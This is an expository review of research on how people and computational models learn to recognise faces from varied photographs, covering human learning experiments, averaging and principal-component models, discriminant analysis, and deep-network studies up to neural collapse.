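Baker and colleagues found that adults could learn a face from a single day's footage. They filmed three women reading a children's story on three days, with different hair, make-up, clothes, lighting and cameras. The 108 adults and 108 children, aged 6 to 13, watched ten minutes of one woman filmed on a single day, ten minutes of her from all three days, or no video. They then tried to tell new photographs of her from photographs of a lookalike. The table gives their d′ scores, where a perfect score is 3.19.

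| Participants | Video from three days | Video from one day | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2.16 | 2.01 | 1.64 |
| Children | 1.35 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Both videos helped the adults, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The children benefited only from the video with three days' footage. They could pick out still frames from the other video, so they had paid attention to it, but they could not apply what they had learned to new photographs.

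The researchers then tested 863 adults online, adding a one-minute video and a one-minute slide show of twelve still frames. All three formats worked equally well. This time, footage from three days had a very small advantage, with average scores of 2.04 versus 1.91. Both averages include people who had watched nothing, which dilutes the difference. If the untrained people in each group scored alike, the gap among trained people was about 0.17.

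It is unclear why adults learned from one day's footage here but not in the experiments by Matthews and colleagues. Baker and colleagues suggest that even a one-day video contains more variation than a few photographs, but their twelve-frame slide show also worked, which counts against this explanation. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a photograph of the woman from another occasion helped, because it stayed in view while participants sorted and they could compare it with her appearance in the video. If that is the reason, one extra photograph from another day may provide much of the benefit of variety, at least for adults.

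The results of matching tasks are mixed as well. In one study that Matthews and colleagues describe, varied photographs improved accuracy when viewers saw them before the test picture. When all the pictures were on screen together, the varied photographs only made viewers more likely to answer "same person". The study's researchers proposed that viewers build a general representation of a face only when they have to remember it. Matthews and colleagues, however, found a benefit whether or not the studied pictures stayed in view, perhaps because their participants had first seen them one at a time. In another study, mentioned by Honig and colleagues, viewers compared photographs with a live person and did no better with four photographs than with one.

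Devue and de Sena (2023), in *The impact of stability in appearance on the development of facial representations*, question whether variety helps at the start of learning in everyday life. They propose that people first store coarse information that takes little effort to remember, such as hairstyle and hair colour, and add finer detail only when the coarse information stops working. If so, someone who always looks the same should be easy to recognise early on but remembered only crudely, while someone whose appearance keeps changing should be harder to learn at first but easier to recognise in the end.

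One study tested how well people recognised 96 actors, half with a stable appearance, like Tom Cruise, and half with a changeable one, like Jared Leto. It used popularity rankings on the film website IMDb as a rough measure of how often people had seen each actor. Participants recognised the stable actors better overall, but this advantage came from the less popular actors. Among the most popular, they recognised the changeable actors better. This is weaker evidence about causes than a learning experiment provides, because the study did not control how much each actor's appearance varied, and a ranking does not show which films a given participant has seen.

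Devue and de Sena suggest that supervision may explain why laboratory studies find an earlier benefit. Participants usually know that ten different-looking photographs show the same woman, but if film viewers don't recognise an actor with a new beard, they learn nothing about how his face varies.

*The role of variability in appearance, exposure and learning procedure*, a preprint, tested the same theory in five experiments. Participants learned two stable and two changeable faces from three to twelve videos of each. They recognised the stable faces better only when the people looked the same in the test pictures as in the videos, so resemblance mattered here too. More videos improved recognition when participants switched between faces during learning, but not when they studied one face at a time. Raviv and colleagues would class this difference as an effect of scheduling.

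### How large the benefit is and where it stops

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. In *Within-person variability promotes learning of internal facial features*, Robins, Susilo and colleagues tested recognition and matching in the same people. Participants learned some faces from twelve different photographs and others from three photographs shown four times each, for the same total time. In the larger of the two experiments, with 143 participants, people later recognised 75% of new pictures of the faces they had learned from twelve photographs and 44% of those they had learned from three. They wrongly claimed to recognise 9% of strangers. When matching pairs of pictures that showed the same person, they were correct 80% of the time for the first group of faces and 71% for the second. The benefit was about the same whether or not the test pictures showed hair and head shape,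 so the varied photographs had taught people more about the inner parts of the face.

The benefit was large for recognition (a standardised difference of about 1.4, where 0.8 usually counts as large) and modest for matching (about 0.4). But twelve photographs again differ from three in number as well as variety. When researchers hold the number constant, the results range widely. In the first experiment by Matthews and colleagues, the scores correspond to a rise from roughly 76% to 85% correct for a viewer with no bias towards either answer. In the online experiment by Baker and colleagues, accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between one day and three days of footage.

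The benefit is also mostly limited to accepting new pictures of the learned person. Murphy and colleagues, Ritchie and Burton, and Robins and colleagues all found no reliable improvement in telling that person from others. Nor does the benefit seem to extend to faces people haven't learned. In the sorting experiment by Andrews and colleagues, students who had just studied 40 varied photographs of two women were no more accurate than other participants with two women they had not seen.

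Short training does not make a stranger as recognisable as a friend. Participants in the experiment by Murphy and colleagues spent almost 13 minutes looking at screens that contained 96 different photographs of each of eight people. They still missed more than a fifth of the new pictures of those people.

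## Statistical models of how one face varies

The learning experiments do not show what people retain from a varied set of photographs. People may store the photographs and recognise a new one only if it resembles one of these, or they may work out something more general about the face. Researchers have built statistical models of both possibilities. The models are far simpler than a brain, but researchers can use them to explain exactly why variation might help and when it should not help.

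### Storing every example

The simplest account is that people store each view of a face and compare new views with the stored ones. Psychologists call this the exemplar account, or pictorial coding. Murphy and colleagues note that it predicts that seeing varied views helps, since a varied set is more likely to contain a view that resembles the next one.

A learner of this kind does not need information about what varies in a face or why, but it also cannot give less weight to differences that are irrelevant to identity. If it has only seen a man clean-shaven, a beard makes a new picture a worse match to every stored picture of him, just as a different pair of eyes would.

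The account also implies that the stored views can stay separate. Menon, Kemp and White tested this in *More than a sum of parts*. They analysed data from 108 students, who watched two short clips of a stranger from different television appearances and then judged a photograph. Sometimes the researchers gave both clips a single name, such as Betty-Sue. At other times they presented the same clips as two people, Betty and Sue, and asked whether the photograph showed either of them. A viewer who relies on whichever clip looks most like the photograph should do equally well both ways. But when the photograph showed the person in the clips, students were right 72.1% of the time after one name and 65.0% after two. The number of names made no difference to how often they rejected similar-looking people.

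So viewers seem to combine what they have seen of a person if they believe they are seeing only one person. The evidence is weaker for still photographs. Menon, Kemp and White say that the same manipulation did not improve accuracy in their earlier study with photographs, but Baker and colleagues say that photograph work by the same team did show a benefit.

### Averaging the examples

The obvious way to combine pictures is to average them. In *Robust representations for face recognition*, Burton, Jenkins and colleagues (2005) did this with internet photographs of celebrities. They marked points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth on every photograph, stretched each face to a standard shape so that the features lined up, and averaged the brightness at each pixel.

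Averaging removes whatever differs from photograph to photograph. If the light comes from the left in some pictures and from the right in others, the average face looks evenly lit, and the program needs no information about lighting. Variety matters as well as number, because if the light came from the left in every picture, the average would keep the shadow as if it were part of the face.

Burton and colleagues compared averages with separate examples in a program that identified new photographs of 50 celebrities. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The program was right 13% of the time with one stored photograph per celebrity, and 25%, 33% and 40% of the time with averages of three, six and nine photographs. Storing the same photographs separately gave worse results, even though it offered more pictures to match. The comparison may have favoured averages, because the program compressed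 every image to 50 numbers, which is enough to describe 50 averages fully but not 450 separate photographs. The researchers do not claim that averages beat examples in general. In a further test, the program recognised 75% of the celebrities whose averages contained 19 photographs.

Jenkins and Burton, in *100% Accuracy in Automatic Face Recognition* (2008), tested averaged photographs of faces on a commercial recognition system. They uploaded images of 25 male celebrities to a genealogy website, whose software searched about 31,000 pictures of famous people for the closest match. It found the right person for 54% of the single photographs and for all 25 averages. When an average was made only from photographs the software had failed to recognise, it still found the right person 80% of the time.

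Weihong Deng and three co-authors objected in a published comment that lining up the features might explain part of the gain from averaging, and that an average had to match only one of several stored pictures of the person. Jenkins and Burton replied that single photographs also had to match only one. They also tested photographs that they had lined up but not averaged, and these did worse than untouched ones (30% against 52%). Deng's group had also pointed out that a security system must reject impostors. *Face averages enhance user recognition for smartphone security* (2015) reports that phones recognised their owners better from a stored average than from a single image, without becoming worse at rejecting other people.

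Human viewers gain less from seeing averages. In the 2005 study, they confirmed a celebrity's name faster when the average combined nine photographs rather than three (732 versus 782 milliseconds), but not reliably more accurately. Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing CCTV*, found that averages did not help people match clear photographs, but did make up for the accuracy people lost with pixelated ones. These results are only indirect evidence about whether people store anything like an average.

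Averaging also loses information. It blurs wrinkles and details of complexion, which may do little harm if they are poor guides to identity. A more serious loss is how much the photographs vary around their average. A man who always has light stubble and a man who alternates between a full beard and none could have much the same average, but a clean-shaven photograph should count as evidence against only the first. *The Episodic Prototypes Model (EPM)* argues that a single lifetime average cannot represent what is typical of a face. This fits the finding by Laurence and colleagues that people's memory of soap opera characters was closest to the characters' oldest appearance.

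### Finding how one face varies

In *Identity from variation*, Burton, Kramer and colleagues (2016) modelled how one person's face varies across photographs, because people may learn a face by learning how it changes. Many earlier theories had assumed that people learn a face by finding measurements that stay constant, such as the distances between its features. According to the paper, nobody has found any such constants, because everything from skin tone to the distance between the eyes changes from one photograph to another.

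The researchers used principal components analysis, a standard method for summarising long lists of numbers. It computes the average of the lists, then finds the pattern of change that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between the lists and their average. This pattern is the first component. Each later component accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences. Adding the right amount of each component to the average rebuilds any of the original lists, and the first few components often give a good approximation.

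Suppose a researcher takes two measurements from photographs of a man, the width of his mouth and how far his eyes narrow, both relative to his average. When he smiles, his mouth widens by 2 units and his eyes narrow by 1, so his photographs give values such as (−2, −1), (0, 0) and (2, 1). A single component along (2, 1) describes them all perfectly. Another man smiles with only his mouth, and his photograph gives (2, 0). The closest point on the first man's component is (1.6, 0.8), which misses by 0.4 on one measurement and 0.8 on the other. The reconstruction error is the average of the squared misses, here 0.4. A component from the second man's own photographs would point along (2, 0) and reduce the error to zero.

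Burton and colleagues applied this reasoning to real faces in five steps.

1. They collected 35 internet photographs of each of ten white Hollywood actors, five women and five men. The face had to be unobscured, upright and roughly frontal, but age, expression, lighting and camera could vary.
2. They separated shape from surface appearance. The positions of 82 points on the face gave 164 numbers for shape. They then stretched each photograph to the actor's average shape and recorded the three colour values of every pixel, which gave 162,450 numbers for appearance.
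3. For each actor, they chose 30 photographs at random and ran the analysis on them, once for shape and once for appearance.
4. They rebuilt the 30 old photographs and the five new ones from the actor's own components. They also rebuilt the five new ones from the components of each of the four other actors of the same sex.
5. They repeated the procedure five times with different sets of 30 and averaged the errors.

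For every actor, the error on new photographs was lower with the actor's own components than with anyone else's, in both shape and appearance. But even with the actor's own components, the error was always higher on new photographs than on the 30 old ones. This suggests that 30 pictures from a web search do not capture a person's whole range, because if they did, the error would have been as low on new photographs as on old ones. Burton and colleagues point out that recognition only requires a new photograph to fit the right person's components better than other people's.

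The researchers conclude that variation within a face is idiosyncratic, meaning that people vary in different ways and not merely by different amounts. A set of components that describes one face well therefore describes another less well. The first three shape components always corresponded to turning or tilting the head, and changes of expression appeared only from the fourth onwards. Later components differed between actors. Some of the women had a make-up component, which might mainly affect the eyes in one and the lips in another, and some of the men had one for facial hair. Even a turn of the head changes each person's photograph differently, since a ten-degree turn moves the tip of a long nose further across the picture than the tip of a short one.

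If this is right, it would explain why people learn a face only by seeing it vary, and why learning one face helps so little with the next, as Andrews and colleagues found when they tested people on women they had not studied. It also predicts that seeing someone at many ages will make them easier to recognise at another age, but not when illness has changed their appearance. People should also learn more from twenty varied photographs than from twenty similar ones, and later experiments with six or ten photographs broadly support this.

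To test whether the components depended on the particular photographs used, the researchers divided 90 photographs of Tom Cruise into three sets of 30 and analysed each separately. The components were very similar across the sets, and the sixth corresponded to opening the mouth in all three. This is reassuring, though they report the test for only one actor.

A more basic problem is that the usual method rebuilds a photograph starting from the average of the training set. If Burton and colleagues did this, rebuilding Tom Hanks from another actor's components also meant starting from that actor's average face. Some of the extra error would then arise because the two men look different, not because their faces vary differently. The different starting point could also help explain why an actor's own components had an advantage from the first component onward.

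The test also compared each actor's components with those of only one other person at a time. Components from hundreds of people might describe a new face much better, so the result shows that some variation is specific to the individual, but not how much. No viewers took part, and the researchers say they are not particularly committed to principal components as a model of human recognition.

### Giving less weight to what varies

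Principal components describe how a face varies, but they do not say how much each feature should count when a program decides whose face it is. For that, Kramer, Young and Burton (2018) added linear discriminant analysis, a technique that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936. It finds combinations of features on which photographs of the same person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. For two people, the rule is:

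w = S⁻¹(m₂ − m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two people's average feature lists. S is the within-person covariance, a table of how much each feature varies among photographs of the same person and which features vary together. The result, w, is a list of weights. To classify a photograph, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above or below the total for the midpoint of the two averages. When features vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides the difference between the averages on each feature by that feature's variance, so a feature gets more weight the more its average differs between the two people and the less it varies among photographs of the same person.

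Suppose the program scores photographs on two features, hair and eyes. Anna's average is (0, 0) and Beth's is (4, 2). Anna then gets a haircut, and her next photograph scores (5, 0). Whether the program recognises her depends on how much hair varied in the photographs it learned from.

| Variance of hair and eyes | Weights | Total at the midpoint (2, 1) | Total for the new photograph (5, 0) | Decision |
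|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 20 | Beth (wrong) |
| 16 and 1 | (0.25, 2) | 2.5 | 1.25 | Anna (right) |

When the variances are 1, the weights equal the differences between the averages, so the new hair dominates the decision. Raising the variance of hair to 16 reduces its weight from 4 to 0.25, and the decision then depends mainly on the eyes. The decision becomes correct once the variance of hair exceeds 6.

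The averages are the same in both rows of the table. A program that stored only averages would call the photograph Beth's in either case, because (5, 0) lies 5 units from Anna's average and about 2.2 from Beth's. The spread of the training photographs is therefore enough to change the answer. (Discounting hair only helps because Anna and Beth also have different eyes. If they did not, the program would have nothing else to go on.)

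### Correct labels and the right variation

The calculation works only if the photographs are correctly labelled by person. Suppose half of Anna's photographs score −4 for hair and half score 4, which gives the variance of 16. A learner who mistakes the second half for another woman will file them under another name. Hair then doesn't vary under either name, so the learner will treat it as a very reliable cue instead of an unreliable one. The British students in the card-sorting experiment, who split each woman's photographs into several piles, risked making the same error about which cues are reliable.

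Burton and colleagues admit that their account is somewhat circular, since viewers must already have recognised a person in several views before they can learn from the differences. Context can often show that the views belong together. During a conversation, for example, a person's face turns and changes expression as they talk, but it is plainly still the same person. In a later paper, *Insights from computational models of face recognition*, Young and Burton (2021) say that successful models seem to combine analysis of the images with outside help in grouping them by person. The grouping may not need to be perfect, at least for averages, which change little if a few photographs of the wrong person are included.

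The misleading feature must also have varied in the training photographs. If Anna and Beth each wore their hair the same way in every picture, the variance of hair stays low and its weight stays high, however many pictures there are. Varying only the lighting or the expression would lower the weights of the features they affect, but not the weight of hair. This may be why Matthews and colleagues found that people learned no more from six frames from a single day than from one photograph. They call for research into which differences between days matter most, such as those in lighting, camera lens, make-up or hairstyle.

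People may weight features in a similar way. *When Brad Pitt Is More Refined than George Clooney* (Devue, 2019) proposes that people give more weight in memory to features that stay stable across encounters. On this theory, the weights can differ from face to face. The discriminant rule is less flexible because, in its standard form, S pools the variation of everyone in the training set. One actor's changes of hairstyle would therefore also reduce the weight of hair for an actor who always looks the same.

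### From known faces to strangers

Kramer, Young and colleagues had already tested the combined method on real photographs in *Robust social categorization emerges from learning the identities of very few faces* (2017). They trained the model on 20 photographs of each of 20 Hollywood actors, after principal components analysis had reduced each photograph to fewer than 90 numbers. The model correctly identified 98% of 200 new photographs of the same actors. It also rejected strangers fairly well, with a d′ of up to 2.89.

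The model was much worse at grouping photographs of unfamiliar people, as humans are. The researchers ran an automatic sorting procedure on 60 photographs of two men the model had learned. Two groups fitted far better than any larger number, and the procedure put every photograph in the right group. For 60 photographs of two men the model had not learned, two groups fitted only slightly better than larger numbers did. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because two-thirds of the known men's photographs came from the training set.

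The same study shows how much labels change what a model extracts from a set of photographs. Before the discriminant step, which uses the identity labels, the best of the first ten components separated men from women with 70% accuracy. After that step, the first discriminant dimension did so with 99.8% accuracy on the training photographs. Nobody had labelled the actors by sex, but a person's sex stays the same across photographs, so it helps to distinguish some identities from others. This dimension also classified 95.5% of 200 new people correctly by sex, and the next dimension classified 91% of them correctly as Black or white. So some of what the model learned from the training faces applied to new ones, though not enough to tell new individuals apart reliably.

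Kramer, Young and Burton's 2018 model of familiarity represented strangers with principal components derived from other people's faces and applied the discriminant step only to familiar people, according to *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2020). Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut used the distances the model had produced between photographs to estimate its d′ at about 0.71 for unfamiliar faces and 3.56 for familiar ones, which correspond to roughly 64% and 96% correct for a judge with no bias towards either answer. Kramer, Young and Burton argued that people, like the model, struggle with strangers because most of the variation within a face is idiosyncratic and viewers have to learn it separately for each person.

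Blauch and colleagues object that the model is considerably worse than people at matching unfamiliar faces, and so exaggerates how much of the variation is specific to each person. They calculate that the model had a d′ of 1.65 on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, compared with 2.58 for human viewers. The model did use the discriminant step for that test, trained on people who were not in it. They suspect that the model would have done worse without this step. If so, learning how some faces vary must help with others.

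That inference is plausible but uncertain. No one reported the model's Glasgow score without the discriminant step, and the estimate of 0.71 comes from different photographs, which may well have been harder to match. There is some mathematical reason to expect transfer, though, because a pooled S cannot discount a feature for one person without discounting it for everyone. If hair or lighting varies in most people's photographs, a model that has learned to discount it should also do better with new people.

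Blauch and colleagues also point out that people had to help the model by marking landmarks on each face, which hides part of the skill recognition requires. They argue further against idiosyncrasy using deep networks trained on large numbers of faces. In their reply, Young and Burton agree with them on several points but see the new results as confirming their own earlier findings. They still stress the role of within-person variability in recognising familiar faces, and they clarify the range over which they consider it idiosyncratic.

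## Face networks trained on controlled sets of photographs

Researchers can choose every photograph that a neural network trains on, whereas they cannot control which faces a child sees growing up. They can then train the same network from scratch on a different set and compare the results. Convolutional networks also learn their own features, while the statistical models relied on people to mark landmarks on each face. These properties make the networks useful for testing how much experience with some faces helps in recognizing others, a question on which Blauch and colleagues disagree with Young and Burton.

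### Sixty-four training sets

Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on 64 sets of photographs. Each network learned to name the people in its set. The photographs came from VGGFace2, a collection of over three million images of more than 8,000 people. The sets covered every combination of 2, 5, 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 people with 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 photographs of each, so the smallest set held two photographs and the largest 300,000.

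The researchers then tested the networks on face verification, using 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs from the web. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose with the number of people in the training set and the number of photographs of each person. It stayed at or below 75% when the set had fewer than ten people, even with 300 photographs of each, and when it had fewer than five photographs per person, even with 1,000 people.

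The only condition with fewer than five photographs per person had just one, so the networks behind the second limit never saw two photographs of the same person. They learned to match 1,000 names to 1,000 pictures without any evidence of how a single face varies. Rosemblaum and colleagues conclude that a network needs experience with both different people and different images of the same person.

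These limits may partly reflect a shortage of photographs, though. The largest set with one photograph per person had 1,000 photographs in all, and the largest set with five people had 1,500. It is fairer to compare sets of the same total size. Networks trained on 10,000 photographs performed about equally well with 50 people and 200 photographs each, 1,000 people and ten each, or combinations in between.

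The study varied the number of photographs of each person rather than their variety, but a larger number of ordinary photographs usually brings more variety too. To test variety alone, researchers could train one network on fifty photographs of each person taken in a single afternoon and another on fifty taken over many years. Rosemblaum and colleagues leave the separate contributions of pose, expression and lighting to future studies.

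### From similar pictures to the same person

The researchers also looked at how the networks' representations changed as the training sets grew. For each of 15 men, they compared a frontal photograph with another frontal photograph, one with the head turned slightly and one with it turned further. They also compared frontal photographs of different men. In raw pixels, two different men facing the camera were more alike than two photographs of one man with his head at different angles. A network trained on all of VGGFace2 instead represented the two photographs of one man as more alike.

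Networks trained on few photographs gave results close to those for raw pixels, while networks trained on many came closer to the fully trained network. With 500 or 1,000 people, ten photographs of each were enough to bring different views of one man closer together than frontal views of different men. The researchers call such a representation "view-invariant", but "view-tolerant" describes it better, because even in the fully trained network the distance between two pictures of one man grew as he turned his head. The main statistical comparison included only 11 men, because the software that lined up the faces failed on four of the photographs with the largest turn.

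Another test used facial features that seem critical to how people recognize identity. In earlier experiments, Naphtali Abudarham and Galit Yovel, two of the study's researchers, had found that replacing these features makes a face look like someone else's, while replacing other features does not. Rosemblaum and colleagues used pictures of 25 faces with either the critical features or the others replaced. The two kinds of edit changed the pixels by similar amounts. In the fully trained network, however, replacing the critical features changed the network's representation of a face about as much as swapping the face for another person's, and replacing the others changed it much less.

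Sensitivity to the critical features grew with the training set. In a linear fit across the 64 networks, it accounted for most of the variation in verification accuracy (adjusted R² = 0.89), while sensitivity to the other features accounted for much less (0.30). The corresponding values for view tolerance were 0.86 and 0.21.

Rosemblaum and colleagues infer that accuracy, view tolerance and sensitivity to critical features depend on similar features of the face. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because almost any two abilities that improve with training will be correlated across networks trained on anywhere from two to 300,000 photographs. The much lower figures for the other features make the inference more plausible. The training did not specify which features people use, so learning to name many people across many photographs can evidently lead a network to rely on those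 features too.

### Learning about faces in general and learning one face

All of these tests used people who were not in the training sets. But in the sorting experiment by Andrews and colleagues, studying varied photographs of two women did not help students sort photographs of two other women. These results are compatible because the networks also did poorly with new people after training on only two or five people.

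Blauch and colleagues studied this kind of transfer by training one copy of VGG-16 on faces and another on a similar number of photographs of objects, and leaving a third untrained. They tested all three on unfamiliar people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The face-trained network had a d′ above 3, which corresponds to at least 93% correct for a judge with no bias towards either answer. The other two stayed below 0.7, or about 64%, so experience with photographs in general was not enough for a network to do well on unfamiliar faces.

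The researchers also trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of the people in their set. Each tenfold increase improved performance on strangers' faces by roughly the same amount, though more people also meant more photographs, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If nearly all the variation within a face were peculiar to that face, training on other people's faces should have helped much less. Blauch and colleagues conclude that much of the useful variation is common to many faces. They accept that some of it is individual, because the networks improved further after training on the people in the test.

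Researchers trained the networks further on photographs of new people to simulate getting to know someone. The face-trained network identified at least 75% of new pictures of a person after as few as ten training photographs, and all of them after as few as 25. The object-trained network remained below 90% for most people, even when it had more than 50 photographs of them. How much a learner gains from photographs of one person therefore depends on what it has already learned from other people.

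To find out which part of the network has to change when it learns a new face, the researchers then retrained the whole network, its last three layers, or only its last layer (the readout). For the face-trained network, how well it verified the newly learned people did not reliably depend on which layers were retrained. With 400 photographs of each of 100 people, retraining the readout alone raised its d′ from under 5 to about 8. The object-trained network did better when its earlier layers were also retrained, but its d′ still reached only about 5.

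A network can learn a face without changing how it represents faces. Suppose the representation separates a woman's daylight photographs from her lamplight ones. If nobody else's photographs lie near either group, the readout can learn weights that give her a high score for both. Two of her photographs will then match because both lead to her name, even though their representations are as far apart as before. In the network, almost all the improvement at the output came from bringing photographs of the same person together. This resembles White and colleagues' finding that familiarity mainly changes how people see variation within an identity.

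Learning which photographs show the same person can also help a model recognise that person at ages the photographs don't cover. *Representations for face recognition* (Burton, 2026) describes statistical models of the faces of 1960s pop stars, whose photographs spanned fifty years. Models that compared images without using names recognised the stars moderately well across ages. Recognition improved considerably when the models also learned to group each star's photographs, even when all the training photographs of a star came from their twenties and the test photograph came from their sixties.

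### The dispute over expertise

These experiments were part of an argument about whether people are experts at recognising faces. Young and Burton (2018) argued in *Are we face experts* that people are experts with familiar faces, but are experts with unfamiliar ones only in the restricted sense that experience influences how well they do. They attributed much of the difficulty with unfamiliar faces to people being unable to tell whether a difference between two pictures comes from the images or from the person.

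Sunday and Gauthier (2018) disagreed in *Face Expertise for Unfamiliar Faces*. According to Blauch and colleagues' summary, they argued that face recognition should be compared with how well people recognise objects in general, and that expertise depends on how far a skill has developed rather than how accurate it is. Rossion (2018) pointed to signs of a specialised skill. For example, turning faces upside down causes characteristic errors even when the faces are unfamiliar, and people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, do much worse than other people with unfamiliar faces. He suggested that familiar faces might have an advantage because of the knowledge, feelings and names attached to them rather than anything visual.

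*Reply to Rossion* (2018) argues that prosopagnosia is not clear evidence of expertise, because it would almost certainly affect any evolved brain basis for face perception as well as acquired skill. The reply adds that people seem to learn particular views of a stranger more readily than the face itself. In *The limits of expertise in face recognition* (2018), Young and Burton explain to Sunday and Gauthier why they judged expertise by independent criteria.

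Part of the disagreement is about the word "expert". Blauch and colleagues compare face recognition to golf. Professional golfers play better on a course they have practised on, but they should still beat amateurs on a course that only the amateurs know, so it would be strange to call the professionals experts only on familiar courses. The analogy also fits how quickly the face-trained network learned new people. But calling people experts does not lower their error rates with strangers, which matter more than the definition to anyone who relies on passport checks.

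The network is useful evidence about people only if it performs roughly as they do. Blauch and colleagues therefore asked 23 students to judge 400 difficult pairs of Australian celebrities. On their first attempt, the students did slightly better than the face-trained network, but the difference could be due to chance. They did clearly better when they repeated the same pairs, although nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers had selected the difficult pairs using another network of the same design, so these may have been especially hard for networks. Some students may also have recognised a few of the celebrities.

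In response to Young and Burton's reply, Blauch and colleagues maintained that matching strangers' faces takes substantial perceptual expertise. They attributed the advantage of familiar faces to a learned link between general visual features and a particular identity.

The models differ less than the dispute suggests. The model by Kramer, Young and Burton also learned new people by adjusting weights on fixed features, which were principal components. The main difference is that a network trained on thousands of people learns features that help to identify many faces, whereas principal components are computed without regard to identity.

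Burton still holds that knowing how one person varies does not necessarily help with another. He also doubts comparisons between people and machines because their experience differs so much in scale. He estimates that a modern person knows about 5,000 faces, while the commercial system Clearview AI draws on 50 billion face images. Viewing them all at one per second would take over 1,500 years. This objection is weaker for the experiments described here, because some networks became view-tolerant with ten photographs of each of 500 people, though that is still far more people than an infant sees.

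### Ten characters from a television series

Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that infants mostly see about three people during their first year, though from many angles. In *A developmentally inspired computational model of face recognition that learns continuously*, Abudarham and Yovel tried to train a network under similar conditions. They collected 1,000 pictures of each of 20 television characters. The pictures varied in pose, lighting and expression but very little in age or hairstyle. In the main procedure, a network learned ten of the characters, and the researchers repeated the training ten times with different random choices.

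The network first learned two characters, then three, and so on up to ten, but it saw real pictures of only two at a time. Training this way normally causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes that help a network recognize new characters ruin its recognition of earlier ones. To prevent this, a second network regenerated pictures of the absent characters from stored codes, and the researchers added those pictures to the training data. Training on all the characters together gave nearly perfect recognition of new pictures of them, and adding regenerated pictures worked about as well once a network had learned six or more characters.

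Both methods reached only about 70% with strangers from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The networks were trained on ten characters with 1,000 pictures each, the same total of 10,000 that Rosemblaum and colleagues had divided among different numbers of people. A shortage of pictures is therefore a less convincing explanation here than it was for five people with 300 pictures each. The training pictures may have included too few people, too little variety in each person, or both. The two studies used different network designs, so their scores are not directly comparable.

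The test pictures of known characters came from the same series as the training pictures, which makes the high accuracy less impressive. Matthews and colleagues found that students who recognised someone in new frames from a familiar video did not necessarily recognise them in pictures from other days. A stricter test would use pictures of the actors outside the series, with different hair and at different ages.

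The model stores each person as several clusters of similar pictures rather than as one average. A character who cuts her hair can have one cluster for long hair and another for short, whereas an average would blend the two. The program identifies a new picture by dividing its distance from each cluster by that cluster's spread, then choosing the cluster with the smallest result. A varied cluster therefore matches a wider range of pictures than a uniform one, so the amount of variation tolerated can differ from person to person. The standard discriminant rule does not allow this.

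Abudarham and Yovel can add a person to this memory without retraining the network. They agree with Blauch and colleagues that getting to know a face need not change the visual features, but they place the new knowledge in a separate memory rather than in the readout.

### Real photographs and synthetic faces

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, varied the kind of picture as well as the task across six networks with the VGG-16 design. Two learned to identify people, one from VGGFace2 photographs and the other from computer-generated faces with varied expression, pose and lighting. Two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, one from real pictures and the other from generated ones. The fifth learned to infer the settings used to generate a face, and the sixth learned to name objects in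 photographs.

The researchers then asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and checked how well distances in each network predicted the order. The networks' predictions were similar for randomly chosen frontal faces, so the researchers also generated pairs for which the predictions differed as much as possible.

Networks trained on real photographs usually matched people's judgments better than networks trained on the same task with generated faces. This held even on the specially designed frontal pairs, which were computer-generated. But when people judged randomly chosen generated faces from different angles, the identification network trained on generated faces did better than the one trained on photographs. On randomly chosen test faces that looked like real photographs, the identification network trained on photographs matched people's judgments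 best.

One possible explanation is that photographs vary in many ways that the designers of a face generator leave out, while deliberate variation in pose helps mainly with generated faces of the same kind. The experiment cannot confirm this, because real and generated faces differ in realism as well as variety. It also measured how closely networks agreed with people about the similarity of faces, and a network could do well on this without being especially good at recognising faces.

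### What happens to the variation inside a network

A network that correctly names a person in very different photographs might have discarded the differences between the photographs, or kept those differences in a form that does not affect the name. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, examined this in a network trained on 5.7 million everyday photographs of about 58,000 people. To control the viewing conditions exactly, they rendered laser scans of 140 heads from five angles under two kinds of lighting. They then recorded the 512 numbers with which the network represented each of the 1,400 images.

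The network's representation separated the 140 people almost perfectly. Each person's pictures formed a cluster that divided into two smaller groups by lighting, and the pictures in each group were arranged in order of viewing angle. From the 512 numbers in the representation, a simple linear classifier could identify the lighting correctly 95% of the time and estimate the angle to within about 6 degrees on average. The network had therefore kept information about lighting and viewing angle, but these affected the representation less than identity did.

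Hill and colleagues also made each face more or less distinctive by exaggerating or reducing its differences from the average face. Exaggerated faces of the same person clustered more tightly across changes in view and lighting, and the network identified them more accurately. Faces close to the average formed groups that mixed different people seen from the same view and in the same lighting. Changes in view and lighting therefore matter more when a face carries less information about identity.

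These results seem to conflict with a discovery about ordinary image classifiers. Developers often continue training after a network labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured what happens in this phase, using three network designs and seven image collections. The last-layer representations of all the training images in each class moved towards a single point, their average. The class averages also spread out until they were equally far apart. Three averages, for example, would lie 120 degrees apart around their common centre. The researchers called the whole pattern neural collapse.

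A common measure of the first part is:

ratio = average of ‖h − μ_class‖² ÷ average of ‖μ_class − μ_all‖²

Here h is the representation of one image, μ_class is the average for its class, and μ_all is the average of the class averages. If the average squared distance is 4 between images and their class average, and 16 between class averages and μ_all, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The ratio approaches zero under neural collapse. Its numerator measures the same kind of variation as S in the discriminant rule. That rule only reweights fixed features, but a deep network can change the features themselves until the variation among its training images almost disappears.

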